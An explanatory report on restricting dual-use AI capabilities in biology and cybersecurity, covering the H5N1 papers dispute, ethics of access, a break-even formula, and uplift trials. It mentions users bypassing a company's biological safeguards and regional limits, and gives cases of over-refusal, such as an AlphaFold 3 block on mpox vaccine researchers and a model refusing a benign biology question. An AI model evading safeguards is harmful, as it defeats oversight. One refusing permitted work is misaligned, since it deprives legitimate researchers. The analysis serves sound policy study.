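# Restricting Dangerous AI Capabilities While Sharing Beneficial Ones

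## Dual-use capabilities and the dispute over who may use them

A dual-use capability can be used for both beneficial work and serious harm. AI systems now have such capabilities, including designing proteins and finding flaws in software. The companies and governments that control these systems therefore have to decide who may use them and on what conditions.

The term "dual use" is older than AI and first referred to technologies with both military and civilian applications, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013), a report for the US Congress. Biologists then widened it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, applied it to research with "the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". Much of biology fits that description, so the board reserved a narrower label,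 "dual use research of concern", for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops or the environment.

The blood-pressure drug captopril shows how closely harmful and beneficial uses of the same knowledge can be related. It came from research on the venom of the Brazilian pit viper, which indigenous peoples in Brazil used as an arrow poison, according to the University of Bristol. *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms* describes how peptides in the venom lower blood pressure by blocking an enzyme that helps make a substance that narrows blood vessels and breaks down another that widens them. The same effect that harms a bitten animal can help a patient with hypertension. Chemists developed the drug by working out how the venom acts, and in 1981 it became the first medicine based on an animal toxin to be approved for human use, according to *From Animal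 Poisons and Venoms to Medicines*. Live vaccines are a more uncomfortable case because a laboratory has to grow a virus to make a weakened version, and an attacker would need that skill too.

In computer security, defensive and offensive capabilities overlap almost completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, plus some they had not. The same search can help defenders patch a flaw before attackers find it, or help attackers break in first. The report therefore warns that safeguards that simply refuse security questions can hamper defenders.

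### What AI changes

Earlier disputes over dual use mostly concerned single items, such as a pathogen sample or a paper. In a general AI model, the same parameters (the numbers it learns in training) support both helpful and harmful uses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy, so suppressing such abilities broadly could impede medicine and defensive research. Developers can try leaving data on dangerous organisms out of training, but *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, cautions that this may also make the model worse at designing vaccines.

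The number of people who have a dangerous capability also matters. A virologist's skills take years of lab work to learn, but a model makes some of them available to everyone with an account on the day it is released. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, argues that these lowered barriers are the most immediate danger. Language models can help inexperienced people search the literature and troubleshoot their work, and can replace some of the know-how that used to take decades to acquire.

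A provider can set conditions on use if it keeps the model on its own computers, an arrangement called hosted access. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, and they receive answers without holding the model itself. The provider can ask users who they are, keep records and close accounts. It can also run a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks whether a request or answer falls in a restricted area, and block whatever it catches. A provider gives up nearly all of this control when it releases an open-weight model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them, including the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

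How much dual-use capabilities should worry a decision-maker depends on uplift, meaning how much more likely or easier a harmful act becomes with a given AI system than with the other means available. An alarming answer that anyone could find in a textbook gives little uplift. Uplift is hard to measure because multiple-choice tests show what a model knows but not what a person could do with its help. Uplift studies get closer by measuring whether AI assistance changes how well people perform relevant tasks. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, interprets the results so far as pointing to an important gap between tested knowledge and real laboratory ability, while also suggesting that AI could give some uplift. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes a physical hurdle, since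 someone must still synthesise and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

The most instructive earlier case concerns H5N1, a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely infects people, but Gottron and Shea report 364 deaths among 615 confirmed human cases by February 2013. It hardly spreads from person to person, and in 2011 nobody knew whether it could ever do so easily. The answer mattered for policy because a likely pandemic would justify far more spending on countermeasures than an impossible one.

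The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to look into it. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both groups produced modified viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research, in separate cages. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets. NIH learned that the results were dual-use only when the groups submitted their papers, Fouchier to *Science* in the United States and Kawaoka to *Nature* in Britain.

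The government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They reasoned that the world needed to know H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that it could prepare, and that this could be shared without the methods. But laboratories tracking the virus in birds and people could use the details, so the government said it was working on a way to give secure access to "those with a legitimate need", though no such mechanism existed yet.

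In January 2012 the researchers agreed to suspend the most contentious experiments for 60 days. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security, and tried to work out who would qualify for selective access, which organisation would run it, and whether the details could stay confidential once shared.

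They found no workable answer in the time available. The people with a legitimate use for the information were varied and spread across the world, and all of them would have to keep it secret. Some participants added that redaction would hide little, because the experiments used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. National laws and international agreements, including a 2011 framework under which states share flu virus samples and the benefits that come from them, complicated matters further. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given the urgency. On public-health grounds, it preferred full disclosure after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public.

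That verdict deserves some discount. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the 22 included both lead researchers and representatives of the institute that had funded them. The extent of the agreement was also in doubt, since NIH representatives questioned reports of a consensus on full publication, according to Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*. Still, the practical objections do not depend on who raised them, and the US Department of Health and Human Services, which had begun designing the access scheme, ended up rejecting it as infeasible for the two papers. Gottron and Shea list what such a scheme would need:

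- criteria for deciding which information to restrict
- a body to store and control it
- a way to assess researchers, including future ones
- penalties for passing it on
- rules for sending it across borders that respect treaties

They also describe a problem with US export law. If the government requires a security review before publication, the research loses its exemption from export controls, and foreign scientists in an American laboratory may then need a licence to take part.

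The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification. The majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might improve surveillance, and feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for pandemics. The minority thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". It also doubted the benefits, arguing that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Both sides said that a mechanism for controlled access was badly needed.

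The US government accepted the advice in April. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which a minister granted that month (CIDRAP News, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012). Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's on 22 June. The pause in research, which was meant to last 60 days, continued until January 2013. A Dutch court upheld the government's position on the licence in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The courts therefore left open whether a state may demand an export licence for a scientific paper.

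### What the dispute left open

The twelve and the six were trying to avoid opposite mistakes. A decision about access can withhold something helpful or release something harmful, and a rule that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Nobody can simply calculate the right balance. Gottron and Shea observe that no method for estimating the probabilities in the H5N1 case is universally accepted, and that analysts can reach different but equally valid conclusions.

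AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is a small, clear example of an AI capability being wrongly withheld. Its developers had planned to stop people from using its API to design certain viral sequences, and the restriction blocked expert vaccine researchers working on mpox. According to the National Academies, the researchers got access after a delay of several weeks. (When a classifier blocks a legitimate request like this, the error is usually called a false positive.) A few weeks' delay is a small loss if the rule prevents a catastrophe. But these were established experts who could press their case, and a less well-known group might have given up. Withholding often harms people who never find out what they missed, while harm from a release is easier to see and may be impossible to reverse.

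In 2011, the phrase "a legitimate need" clearly covered flu surveillance laboratories but did little to settle who else should have access. Zimmer (2011), in *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, reported an objection from the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who said that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem. A list of approved recipients will tend to leave out such people. AI companies face the same difficulty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

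The H5N1 case also did not settle who decides. The NSABB could only advise, and the US government could ask the journals to hold back but could not order them to. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks, published its paper, and announced that it would not redact papers or limit them to selected readers in future. The editors of *Science* favoured an international system for sharing information with those who need to know. The Dutch government had a legal veto over only one of the two papers. For AI in biology, companies are left to make most of these decisions, because the United States had no federal law establishing broad regulatory authority as of November 2026. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk research does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain countries.

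Selective sharing looks more feasible now than it did at the WHO meeting in Geneva. The 2012 scheme would have given people a text, which any reader could repeat. With hosted access, the provider keeps the capability and can monitor users and cut them off, which makes it much easier to store the material and limit its spread. Users can still pass on individual answers, however, and the provider still has to choose criteria, check people in other countries and find an effective penalty. The WHO meeting's doubts about those three tasks still apply. None of this helps a developer that releases open weights, which has to decide, as the journal editors did, what to make public permanently.

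## Deciding what is owed, and to whom

Before a provider sets criteria for access, it has to decide whether anyone is owed access to a capability or whether access is a favour. A hospital virologist, for example, might have patients with an infection that the standard test keeps missing. She asks an AI model which changes in the virus might be hiding it, so that the hospital can get a test that works. Someone who wanted to spread a virus that hospitals could not detect might ask much the same question. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, list work that would help a pathogen evade diagnosis among their "experiments of concern", a category they take from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council.

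### Helping when it costs little

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice do wrong if they don't. His best-known example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by should wade in, since muddy clothes are trivial next to a death. Singer added that distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger starving ten thousand miles away has as strong a claim to help as the child. Answering the virologist takes the provider only a little computing time, and her patients may be very ill, so it seems the provider should answer, wherever the hospital is.

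The usual complaint against Singer is that his principle demands too much. There is always another stranger to save, and a person who followed the principle consistently would have to give up most of what they own. Most people regard that kind of sacrifice as admirable but not compulsory. The complaint is a good deal weaker when the helper is an AI company, because answering one more hospital hardly changes what the company can do with the rest of its resources. (Vetting applicants costs more, but it is still an ordinary business expense.)

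A bigger difficulty is that opening up a dual-use capability puts people at risk who had no part in the decision, whereas wading into the pond hurts nobody else. Singer requires us to help only when doing so causes little harm to ourselves or others, so his argument gives the virologist a claim only if the added risk is small. His argument also doesn't require anyone to hand over tools, just as the passer-by has to get the child out of the water but doesn't have to provide swimming lessons. If the provider can get a working test to the hospital some other way, it has done what Singer asks.

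### The right to take part in science

A claim based on human rights goes further. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights puts a similar right into a treaty. *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is the fullest official interpretation of the two articles.

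To "share" in science could mean receiving its products or helping to do it. The Committee points out that the equally official French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Declaration use the word for "participate". The Committee concludes that the right covers both, and rejects a rigid split between scientists and a public "entitled only to enjoy the benefits" of their research. It also counts knowledge as a benefit, alongside vaccines and fertilisers. On this reading, a state that supplied the hospital with a finished test but kept its staff from doing research would honour only part of the right.

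The Committee's account of the right's limits is probably the most useful part of the document for anyone designing an access policy. A restriction must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and be compatible with the nature of the right. It must also be proportionate, which means that the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve its aim, and the burden must not outweigh what the restriction achieves. States carry a "strict burden of justification" when they limit the content of research.

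The Committee applies this test to drug control, which is a fairly close parallel. International conventions classify some substances as harmful and medically worthless, which impedes research even where there is credible evidence of a medical use, as with cannabis for certain epilepsies. The Committee asks states to review the restrictions regularly and to justify research bans like any other limit on the right, but it does not ask them to abandon drug control. By the same test, a flat ban on the virologist's question would be hard to defend if confirming where she works would remove most of the danger.

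The right to science is fairly weak as law. In *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann describe the right as neglected and note that the Committee's comment is not binding. The Committee maintains that courts can enforce the right but allows states "a wide margin of discretion" in how they fulfil it. The virologist would probably struggle to win a court order for access to a particular model.

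### What people who bear the risk can ask for

People who never use a capability may still suffer from its misuse. According to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, they have a right to know about the risks and to take part in controlling them. The Committee considers serious harm unacceptable if someone imposes it "without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected". In disputed cases, it wants the risks made public so that society can decide whether to accept them.

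Bearing the risk of a capability doesn't by itself entitle people to use it. The virologist's neighbours bear the risk, so they have a stake both in having a test that works and in nobody releasing a virus that the test can't find. They can more plausibly demand a say in the decision and protection from its results. Computer security is a clearer case. A hospital faces attackers who use AI to find security flaws, whether or not its own staff may use such a system. The company that built the system has helped to create that danger, so it ought at least to make sure the hospital gets warnings and patches.

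### Supplying the means

The main reason to withhold a capability is that someone may use it to do terrible harm. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Miller (2013) proposes a "no means to harm" principle, which says that people should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm, even if the providers do not want that harm done. The principle assumes that the recipients will do great harm if they get the chance. Miller does not treat the principle as absolute, since it is presumably right to give police officers guns to defend themselves and others.

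This principle gives the provider little reason to refuse the virologist once the provider knows who she is, because she isn't going to hurt anyone. But it does weigh against answering everyone who asks the same question. The provider therefore has to judge a policy rather than a single reply, and the objection to the policy weakens as the provider gets better at telling users apart.

Uniacke, in another chapter of the same book, argues that people must answer for someone else's act if they could reasonably foresee it and gave that person the means or the opportunity. On this view, a provider may have to answer for an attack even though the attacker is to blame. One of her examples is a bartender who takes due care but knows that, sooner or later, a customer will drive home drunk and perhaps kill someone. The bartender has to take that into account even though the driver does the killing.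 She contrasts this with someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that the Gestapo will kill a hostage in revenge. That person has not given the Gestapo the means to kill anyone. A supplier that meets both of Uniacke's conditions has a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent the harm. An AI company with millions of users is in much the same position as the bartender, because it can expect that a few of them are malicious without knowing which.

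Good intentions alone don't excuse causing harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend, but only if the good is weighty enough to justify the harm and can't be achieved without it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, reaches a similar position by considering ordinary commerce. A firm whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs should consider the risk of misuse when it decides which customers to supply. Its lack of intent may weaken this obligation but does not remove it.

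Miller accepts that another person's later choice can reduce a scientist's responsibility, and that scientists may bear none for an outcome that is improbable, far off and dependent on many other people's decisions. This reasoning applies to a company that teaches basic genetics to schoolchildren, even if one of them eventually becomes a bioterrorist, but not to a company that helps an anonymous user hide a particular virus from tests.

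A provider might also say that a competitor or an open-weight model would give the same help anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while a colleague stands ready to do it in his place. The colleague's readiness does not make the officer less guilty. Availability elsewhere still matters for a provider, though, because it lowers the uplift and so makes the loss to the virologist harder to justify.

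### Doing harm and failing to help

The virologist's patients may die if the provider refuses to answer, and victims of an attack may die if it answers everyone. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether these two kinds of death count equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case on each side.

Philippa Foot argued that people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to aid, so harming someone takes more justification than failing to help. Frances Kamm tests this with a case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill five others. Clearly the bystander must leave the trolley alone, whereas if harming were no worse than not helping, the bystander could toss a coin. If giving an attacker the means counts as harming, a provider that expected as many deaths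 from answering as from refusing should refuse.

James Rachels thought such intuitions mislead. He imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns his cousin in the bath, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Neither seems to have behaved better, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue may be equally bad, but that killing can still be much harder to justify.

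Jonathan Bennett's version of the objection is strongest here. He held that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the difference disappears when both are equally hard to avoid. A provider can refuse a request about as easily as it can answer one. If Bennett is right, the undiagnosed patients count just as much as the victims of an attack.

Supplying a tool is hard to classify, even for people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Foot called removing an obstacle to a harm already under way "enabling", and treated it as a way of allowing harm. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, observe that moral philosophers have usually assumed every case is either doing or allowing, while psychologists have studied enabling as a separate concept. A provider that helps an attacker contributes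 something new to the plot, which is worse than removing an obstacle, but the attacker still has to choose to go ahead and carry out the attack. So the distinction favours withholding the tool, though less strongly than if the provider were releasing a virus itself.

It also matters who is refusing. A company that declines to serve the hospital fails to help, while a government that forbids a willing company to serve it is interfering. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expects states to justify any obstacles they create to scientific collaboration across borders. Kamm's account of letting die suggests why the company's position is easier to defend: the person left without help loses only what that help would have provided. The government takes away help that another party was ready to give.

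### Benefits without the capability

Much of this conflict goes away if the provider asks what the virologist needs. A provider can owe people a benefit without owing them the capability that produced it. For example, a manufacturer can owe people a vaccine but not its laboratory, and a software company can owe its customers a patch but not the AI system that found the flaw.

Miller and Selgelid recommend looking for solutions of this kind. They argue that ethical dilemmas often call for a new option, and that weighing the existing ones more carefully may be the wrong approach. Their example is publishing sensitive findings in a form that only people with security clearance can replicate. They concede that such an option isn't always available. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* similarly says that researchers should ask whether another approach would bring similar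 benefits at less risk.

Sharing the product is enough if it exists, suits the people who need it and reaches them in time at a price they can pay. A patch for a popular web browser meets all of these conditions. But there are several common situations in which the benefit and the capability do not come apart:

- **Nobody else will make the product.** The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights notes that private money goes to profitable research and has passed over the so-called neglected diseases. A laboratory whose local disease interests no company has to do its own research or go without.
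- **The problem is peculiar to one place.** If a hospital runs software that its own staff wrote, no outside company is likely to be looking for the flaws in it.
- **The recipients are the ones making the product.** It would have been useless to offer a finished mpox vaccine to the researchers whom AlphaFold 3's restriction blocked, because they were trying to develop one. The laboratories tracking H5N1 likewise needed to know which changes to look for, and a vaccine could not have told them.

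The Committee also has a longer-term objection, that advising poor states to concentrate on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between countries. Similarly, a hospital that only ever receives finished tests depends on its supplier's priorities and goodwill. This is a serious argument for building up research in poorer countries, but it doesn't show that any given laboratory needs the most dangerous capability. Most of what a virology department has to learn is material that nobody proposes to restrict.

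If the virologist only needs a working test, the provider or a specialist laboratory could run the analysis and send her the result. If the virus keeps changing and she has to revise the test every few weeks, sending each question away may be too slow, and she has a good case for using the model herself. Even then, her case is only for help with this virus and this test, not for a model with all its safeguards removed.

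### Who has to act

The Covenant binds states. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants states to impose a legal duty of human rights due diligence on companies, big technology companies in particular, and to make the multinationals they control meet that duty abroad. So the virologist's claim under the right to science is mainly against her own government, which can ask other governments for help. The company's duty is a moral one unless a state has written it into law. Singer's argument, by contrast, applies to anyone who can help at little sacrifice, so if only one company has a capable enough model, it applies to that company.

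Companies are not ideal judges of their own duties. Miller warns that a firm may give too much weight to its commercial interests when it expects a less scrupulous rival to go ahead with a risky experiment. The same interests could lead it to neglect a small hospital that brings in little money. But companies can't leave the whole question to regulators either. Douglas examines a division of moral labour in which scientists pursue knowledge and other people worry about how it is used. He finds that it justifies at most a very weak form of the view that scientists may ignore the likely uses of their work, and that this weak form has little practical bearing on dual-use research.

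The duty to produce a benefit can fall on a different body from the one with the duty not to arm an attacker. The Committee asks states to finance important research that the market neglects, and mentions market entry rewards, which pay a developer for successful work regardless of later sales. If a foundation paid for a test for the virologist's local infection, the provider might not have to open up the capability.

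A duty to aid usually leaves some choice about whom to help, so a company that can't review every request could reasonably start with a few diseases. But the Committee treats non-discrimination as an immediate obligation on states, and its list of prohibited grounds includes national origin and poverty. A company that applies the same standard can't turn away a hospital for being in a poor country while admitting equally risky applicants elsewhere. The company also has less choice as the need becomes more specific. The passer-by may not walk past the pond because he gave to charity last week. If the company knows that it has the only means of finding out what is wrong with these patients, the virologist looks more like the drowning child than like one good cause among many.

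The duty not to supply the means of harm leaves a company much less choice. The company owes this duty to everyone who might get hurt, and can't make up for arming one attacker by turning away ten others.

### Weak benefits and remote harms

Arguments about access often make the mistake of treating any benefit as a claim. Some people defended the H5N1 experiments as a route to vaccines, but others thought they were unlikely to lead to any. Miller remarks that if the doubters were right, this justification fails. A benefit has to be reasonably likely to count for much, and even a likely one may not create a duty. Uniacke points out that the basic question in a dual-use case is whether an activity is permissible, which is different from whether anyone is obliged to do it.

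Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research because they value knowledge and free inquiry for their own sake. That presumption is a much stronger argument against a government banning a curious scientist's work than for a company's obligation to give her access to its model.

The opposite mistake is to treat any conceivable harm as decisive. Miller observes that the first baseball bat was dual-use in a trivial sense, since people can hit each other with it. He reserves the term for new means of doing very great harm. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues that people sometimes use "dual use" as a moral accusation, when it should prompt a response proportionate to the risk.

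A strict version of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it will not cause serious harm. No provider could prove that about answering a virology question, or prove that no patient will die because it refused, so a provider that applied the rule evenly could neither answer nor refuse. Smithson, in a chapter on uncertainty in dual-use decisions, points out that anyone who would ban a project unless the odds against misuse were overwhelming must believe that the ban does very little harm compared with the misuse. That may be true of refusing a request to make a virus more deadly, but it is much harder to believe when the refusal leaves a hospital unable to diagnose its patients.

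To justify turning the virologist away, the provider would need to show a realistic way its answer could lead to serious harm, and explain why neither checking who she is nor giving a narrower answer would prevent it. If the provider can do that, it is not obliged to answer her, however urgent her need. It would still have good reason to help get her patients a working test by other means.

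## Estimating what access would bring and what it would risk

A provider that can describe a realistic way for its answers to lead to serious harm still has to judge how likely that harm is and whether preventing it is worth what blocked users would lose. Much of this is guesswork, but writing the comparison as a formula at least shows which guesses matter most.

### The break-even calculation

A restriction saves more lives than it costs if:

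*p* × *H* × *s* > *B* × (1 − *k*)

- *p* is the added probability of catastrophe, or how much open access would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack above what it would be anyway.
- *H* is the number of people such an attack would kill.
- *s* is the share of the added misuse that the restriction prevents. It is less than 1 because some attackers will get round the safeguards or pass the vetting.
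- *B* is the number of lives that open access would save each year.
- *k* is the share of that benefit that survives the restriction, because vetted users keep their access.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill 10 million people and the restriction would prevent half of the added misuse. Open access would save 1,000 lives a year and vetted access would save 900, so the restriction would lead to 100 more deaths a year. The expected deaths it prevents equal the deaths it causes when *p*, the yearly chance that open access would add an attack, is 100 divided by 5 million, or 1 in 50,000. If *p* is higher, the restriction is worth having.

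At 1 in 50,000, open access would cause one extra catastrophe every 50,000 years on average. It may seem odd that such a remote danger could justify turning away researchers whose work saves lives, but the harm is so large that even a tiny chance of it counts for a lot. The break-even point moves when the other inputs change:

| Change to the example | Lives the restriction costs per year | Break-even added probability per year |
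|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Vetted access keeps 99% of the benefit | 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| No vetted access at all | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The restriction prevents only 5% of added misuse | 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The attack kills 100,000 people | 100 | 1 in 500 |

A provider can learn something about several of these inputs, for instance by counting the researchers it turns away and paying people to try to get round its safeguards. The added probability is much harder to pin down, and the answer depends mostly on it. If it is 1 in 1,000, the restriction in the original example saves 5,000 lives a year and loses 100. If it is 1 in a million, the restriction saves five and still loses 100.

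The formula counts a patient who dies for lack of a treatment and a victim of an attack as equal losses. People who think harming is worse than failing to help will reject this. They could count each victim of an attack twice, which would halve the break-even probability. Also, *p* has to be a net figure, because open access may help laboratories detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine in time.

### Added to what?

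The *p* in the formula measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. Its apparent size depends on what the release is compared with.

Researchers usually compare people who have AI with people who have only web search. This comparison is a sensible way to measure what AI adds overall, but it tends to overstate what a new model adds, because an attacker who can't use the newest model can use last year's.

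For some decisions, the right comparison is with one particular older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a user asks the company's Fable 5 model a restricted biology question, the system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5, as a fallback. Attackers and legitimate users therefore lose only the extra help that Fable 5 would give over Opus 5, which is much less than losing AI help altogether.

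Restricting a model is hardest to justify when open-weight models offer the same help, because nobody can withdraw them. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which the blog's author and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research a method for clearing human cells out of patient samples before sequencing. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and Quick scored the best two open-weight reports at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question graded by one person is not enough to rank the models, but the help Opus 5.5 refused to give was clearly available elsewhere.

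It didn't delay the researchers much either, since they had other answers within half an hour. A good substitute reduces both the benefit and the risk of access, and it changes the decision only if it suits attackers better than legitimate users, or the reverse. For example, a hospital's rules may forbid staff from using an unapproved open-weight model, while an attacker has no such rules. That would be an argument for opening access to the hosted model. On the other hand, a substitute may handle routine questions well but fail on the hardest steps of an attack, which gives the provider a reason to restrict help with only those steps. Any such judgement goes out of date, and *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines one way that even a withheld tool might become available.

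Companies can also misuse the idea of marginal risk. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without restrictions. Each can truthfully claim that restricting its own model would prevent nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. But if both restricted their models, the protection might be well worth having. An estimate of zero marginal risk may therefore be correct for one company but a poor basis for decisions by a regulator, or by companies that could agree on a common rule.

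### Novices in the laboratory, 2025

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading an AI safety evaluation like any other scientific paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. The largest hands-on study of uplift in biology is a good one to read this way first.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant lab work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in an equipped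 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three. The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

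| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Those last figures represent four people with AI and five without. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect.

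When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. I agree with them that the mid-2025 models probably didn't give novices a large advantage.

 A modest advantage remains quite possible.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors notes that it tested only whether novices could do this kind of lab work. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts would be considerably harder. The co-author also warns that such trials may understate real-world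 effects, since people take time to learn to use a model well. In this trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image to it, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI made a much bigger difference to tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. The study is also relevant to *s*, the share of misuse prevented, because nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Those safeguards dated from 2025, and providers have tightened them since.

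### Why the 2025 models helped so little

Better models could make a large difference if the novices failed because of bad advice from the models, but would make little difference if they failed for lack of manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. The researchers went through the participants' AI conversations and lab notebooks for the cloning task. Before assembling anything, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17. That takes no manual skill, so a model ought to be able to help.

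Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original study recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces, with the right ones among them. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, where the original coding implied about 21%. (The higher figure is probably a little flattering, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench.)

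Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were worse at answering badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That inference is reasonable, but only another trial could measure whether the better advice helps novices succeed in a laboratory.

Newer models still give bad advice on harder problems. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can produce complete cloning designs and protocols, and the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Its failures rarely came from missing basic facts; more often it left out something like a necessary control experiment, which a novice would be unlikely to notice.

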